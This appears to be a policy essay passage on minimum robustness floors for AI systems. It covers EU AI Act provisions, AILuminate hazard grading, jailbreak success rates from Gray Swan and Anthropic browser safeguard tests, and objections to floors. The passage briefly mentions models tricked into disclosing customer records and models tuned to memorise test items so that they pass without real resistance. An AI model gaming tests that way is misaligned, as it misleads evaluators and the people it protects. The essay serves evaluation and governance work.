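Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must address adversarial examples, among other threats, where appropriate. The article sets no minimum score, attack budget or test method, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

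Other parts of the Act require disclosure about specific groups of people. Under the Commission's *Article 13*, a system's instructions must state its accuracy and robustness and, when appropriate, its performance for such groups. The Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to give accuracy for these groups as well as overall. A developer could report a low figure for one group without breaching these disclosure duties, although the figure might be evidence that the system breaches another duty.

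The Commission's *Article 9* contains the closest thing to a floor. Developers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and overall, so a low average is not enough if one hazard remains unacceptable. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. But the article doesn't supply the thresholds or mention attack budgets, and nothing in these provisions explicitly requires accuracy under attack for each group. A developer could still use Article 9 as the framework for setting floors like those for the office assistant.

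None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed that date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products under Annex I.

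### Grades and results by hazard

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots with a benchmark called AILuminate. Its page *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a grade for each type of hazard and an overall grade, all on a scale from Poor to Excellent. Most grades compare a system's share of violating responses with that of a reference system built from two smaller open models. MLCommons gives a grade of Good for 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate and Poor for more than three times. Excellent requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

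A relative grade does not set a floor, because the failure rate it allows depends on the reference system's. If the reference system gave violating responses to 8% of prompts on one hazard and 1% on another, a system could violate on 12% of the first and 1.5% of the second and be graded Good on both. The grade would allow eight times the failure rate on the first hazard, even if that hazard did more harm. MLCommons also lets companies advertise the overall grade without the hazard grades, and its rules on publicising results give the example of a chatbot with a "top-level grade" of Very Good.

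The size of the test limits how well it can support a grade for a single hazard. The official test has 12,000 private prompts across 12 hazards, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. If they are evenly divided, each hazard has 1,000. With no violations in those 1,000, the 95% upper bound on the hazard's violation rate would still be 0.3%, three times the limit for Excellent. With all 12,000 prompts, the upper bound on the overall rate would stay below that 0.1% limit with up to six violations.

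The benchmark also uses a fixed set of prompts, so its grades don't measure robustness against an adaptive attacker.

None of these three precedents sets a floor for accuracy under attack. Euro NCAP sets minimums, but its tests don't involve an attacker. The AI Act covers attacks and groups but gives no numbers. AILuminate grades by hazard but doesn't require a minimum grade or use an adaptive attack.

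Some newer projects come closer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often jailbreaks break a model's safeguards on chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, the rate for chemical misuse within one attempt was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These results are broken down by slice, but they are not tied to a pass mark. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with a "shared security floor" of defences that other developers already use. A requirement to use proven defences is easier to enforce than a required score, but a developer can install a defence badly, so an operator still needs to test the result.

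### Objections to floors

Critics can fairly call any exact minimum arbitrary. A 1% limit passes a failure rate of 0.9% and rejects one of 1.1%, though there is little practical difference between them. Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so a car that scores 79.879% gets 79% and can lose its fifth star. It is also phasing in the thresholds for two stages to give manufacturers time. Five stars require 60% in safe driving in 2026 and 70% in 2027, before the full 80% applies. How easily people are injured isn't changing over those years, so the thresholds partly reflect what the industry can achieve.

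A small change in the floor can determine which safeguards an operator can use. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 without extended thinking on the 389 browser scenarios with two sets of safeguards. Attackers succeeded in one scenario against the older set and three against the updated set, so the upper bounds on the attack success rate were about 1.2% and 2.0%. In real use, the updated set raised false alarms 15 times less often. An operator with a floor of 98% could use the updated set, but one with a floor of 98.5% would have to keep the older set.

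An operator who releases a model with a 7% failure rate on customer records has accepted that rate, even without setting a minimum accuracy. Deriving the minimum from expected attacks and tolerable losses at least lets other people dispute the assumptions. The operator can also publish the score and its bound so that readers with a different minimum can judge the model themselves.

A more serious objection is that developers who know the slices have a reason to tune for those and neglect the rest. Methods that raise accuracy on the weakest class also usually lower it somewhat on others. To an extent, a floor is meant to make developers focus on the listed slices. If the office assistant becomes harder to trick into disclosing records, customers benefit even if the developer only wanted to pass the test. Tuning does harm when the model learns the test items instead of learning to resist the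 attack, or when it gets much worse on an unlisted slice.

Keeping test items private, as MLCommons and Gray Swan do, reduces the risk of memorisation. Private items lose some of their value each time a developer sees the results and adjusts the model, so evaluators have to replace them. A floor for the overall score, and a fresh search for weak slices at each release, can catch neglect outside the critical slices. An operator who finds a serious new weakness can add it to the list.

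Small samples are a harder problem because a rare slice may also be one of the most dangerous. With 17 cases of a rare cancer and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 16%. Collecting more cases is the best solution but may take years. The evaluator could merge the slice with a similar one, but that assumes the model performs similarly on both, which the test was supposed to check. The evaluator could also produce ten altered versions of each image, but these would not be independent cases.

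When there is too little evidence to tell whether a slice meets its floor, passing it would defeat the purpose of the floor, but failing it could deny patients with a rare disease a system that would have helped them. A reasonable compromise is to use the system on that slice only with a doctor's review, and to publish the number of cases and the upper bound on the system's miss rate. If doctors working without the system miss these cancers at a rate above that bound, the case for using it is stronger.

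Somebody also has to decide which slices are critical. Developers know the model but often don't know how customers will use it, and they benefit from choosing slices where it does well. Operators know how it is used but may weigh their own losses more heavily than those of the people affected. In the office example, the company might care most about false invoices because it pays for them, while customers would care more about their records. Under Article 9, the developer makes the initial judgement, whereas Euro NCAP's thresholds come from a body other than the manufacturers.

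For AI systems, operators could propose the slices, with input from the people a failure would harm, and an outside evaluator could check the list against known incidents. Some disagreement will remain, but adding every proposed slice wouldn't solve it, because each one makes it harder for a good model to pass. Whoever settles the list should publish the rejected slices and the reasons, so that the list can be revised if an incident later occurs on one of them.
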